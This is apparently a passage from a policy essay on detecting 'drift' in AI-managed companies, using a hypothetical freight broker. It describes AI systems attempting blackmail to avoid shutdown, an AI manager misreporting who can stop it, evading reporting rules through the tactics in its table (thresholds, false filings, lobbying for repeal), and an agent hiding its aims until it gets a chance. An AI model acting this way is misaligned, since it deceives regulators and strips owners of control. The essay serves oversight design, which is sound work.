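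Some important facts never reach a third party. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that much of the evidence on automated research exists only inside AI companies, which use their new systems internally first. It suggests that governments require companies to submit standard reports on this to officials and outside auditors. Sellers may also fail to recognize an agent, since six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

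Privacy also limits monitoring through cloud providers. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Asking an organization who can switch off its AI manager is far less intrusive.

The two kinds of disclosure work best in sequence. An official can use resource data to choose which freight brokers to ask about, then use the answers about authority and shutdown to identify which of them have drifted.

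### Six kinds of evasion

| Kind | Earlier example | What the freight broker's manager might do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying under a threshold | TCI's swaps with eight banks | Divide its swaps so that neither bank has to file | Adding up everything one owner controls |
| Changing legal form | Remaining an LLC instead of becoming an AIC | Put the data center in a type of entity the law does not mention | Duties that depend on who makes the decisions |
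| Using an intermediary | Cloud resellers | Rent through whichever reseller asks least | Duties that pass down the chain |
| Filing falsely | Invented or paid owners on company registers | Describe a computing business as freight brokerage | A second record from someone else |
| Not filing | Unregistered foreign agents | Skip a report when the fine is smaller than the cost | Suppliers that refuse to deal with companies that have not filed |
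| Getting the rule repealed | Ownership reports and the 2023 order | Pay a trade group that lobbies against the rule | A statute, and published figures that people would miss |

The first three are often legal and require no lying, and an AI manager might adopt them simply by looking for the lowest price.

Penalties that require willfulness would not apply to an owner who did not know about the drift. A law could presume, as Delaware's draft does, that a company knows what its agent knows. It could also set a moderate fine for any missing report and a much larger one for a deliberate lie. Honest owners would sometimes be fined for their agents' mistakes, but the risk of a fine would also give them a reason to check on their agents.

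Repeal did more damage to ownership reporting than evasion by any single company. Repeal can happen without AI, but AI-run companies could make it more likely if their managers came to treat lobbying as a cheap way to cut costs. The shutdown test might survive a change of government better than most rules because it is short, easy to explain, and places almost no burden on an attentive owner.

### When the AI drafts its own filing

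The AI manager would probably prepare all the freight broker's reports, including the one that states who can shut the AI down. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an AI system will report candidly on who can stop it.

An innocent error is more likely at the freight broker. The manager's instructions describe a freight company, so its report may describe one too. A second AI system could check the draft, but it might make the same mistake if it read the same instructions.

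Raw records are safer than summaries. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which human employees rarely do. The software that keeps the log should be outside the manager's control. Agents work too fast and produce too much for most people to read the whole log, so an official should compare samples of it with the bank's records.

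The owner herself should answer a few questions without help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but that none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. Neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. An examiner could test the freight broker's owner in a ten-minute call by asking what the company earns most of its money from, how many subsidiaries it has, and whom she would call to stop the manager that night. Forgetting a subsidiary is understandable, but answering "freight" to the first question would show that she has not understood her own accounts.

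### Can a filing show intent?

Drift is a change of aims, and no disclosure form, however long, can show what a company or an AI system is really aiming at.

A regulator can look for drift by comparing what the responsible human asked for with what the company now does, since both leave records. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests an "agent card", a public or restricted description of an agent, that could list both the goal its user gave it and the goal it appears to be achieving. For the freight broker, the first entry would mention freight rates and the second would describe a business that rents out computing. The regulator could then show both entries to the owner and ask whether she approves.

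If she does not approve, the company has drifted, and she can use the shutdown power she has just tested. If she approves, the company has grown in a direction she accepts, and she becomes responsible for it. She might approve largely because of the profits, and her approval would not help the truckers who wait 90 days for their money, but they would at least know whom to hold responsible.

This method fails if an AI manager runs an ordinary freight business while it waits for a chance to do something else. Its conduct would match its instructions, its owner would approve, and every filing would be accurate. Only tests of the model itself might find the problem.
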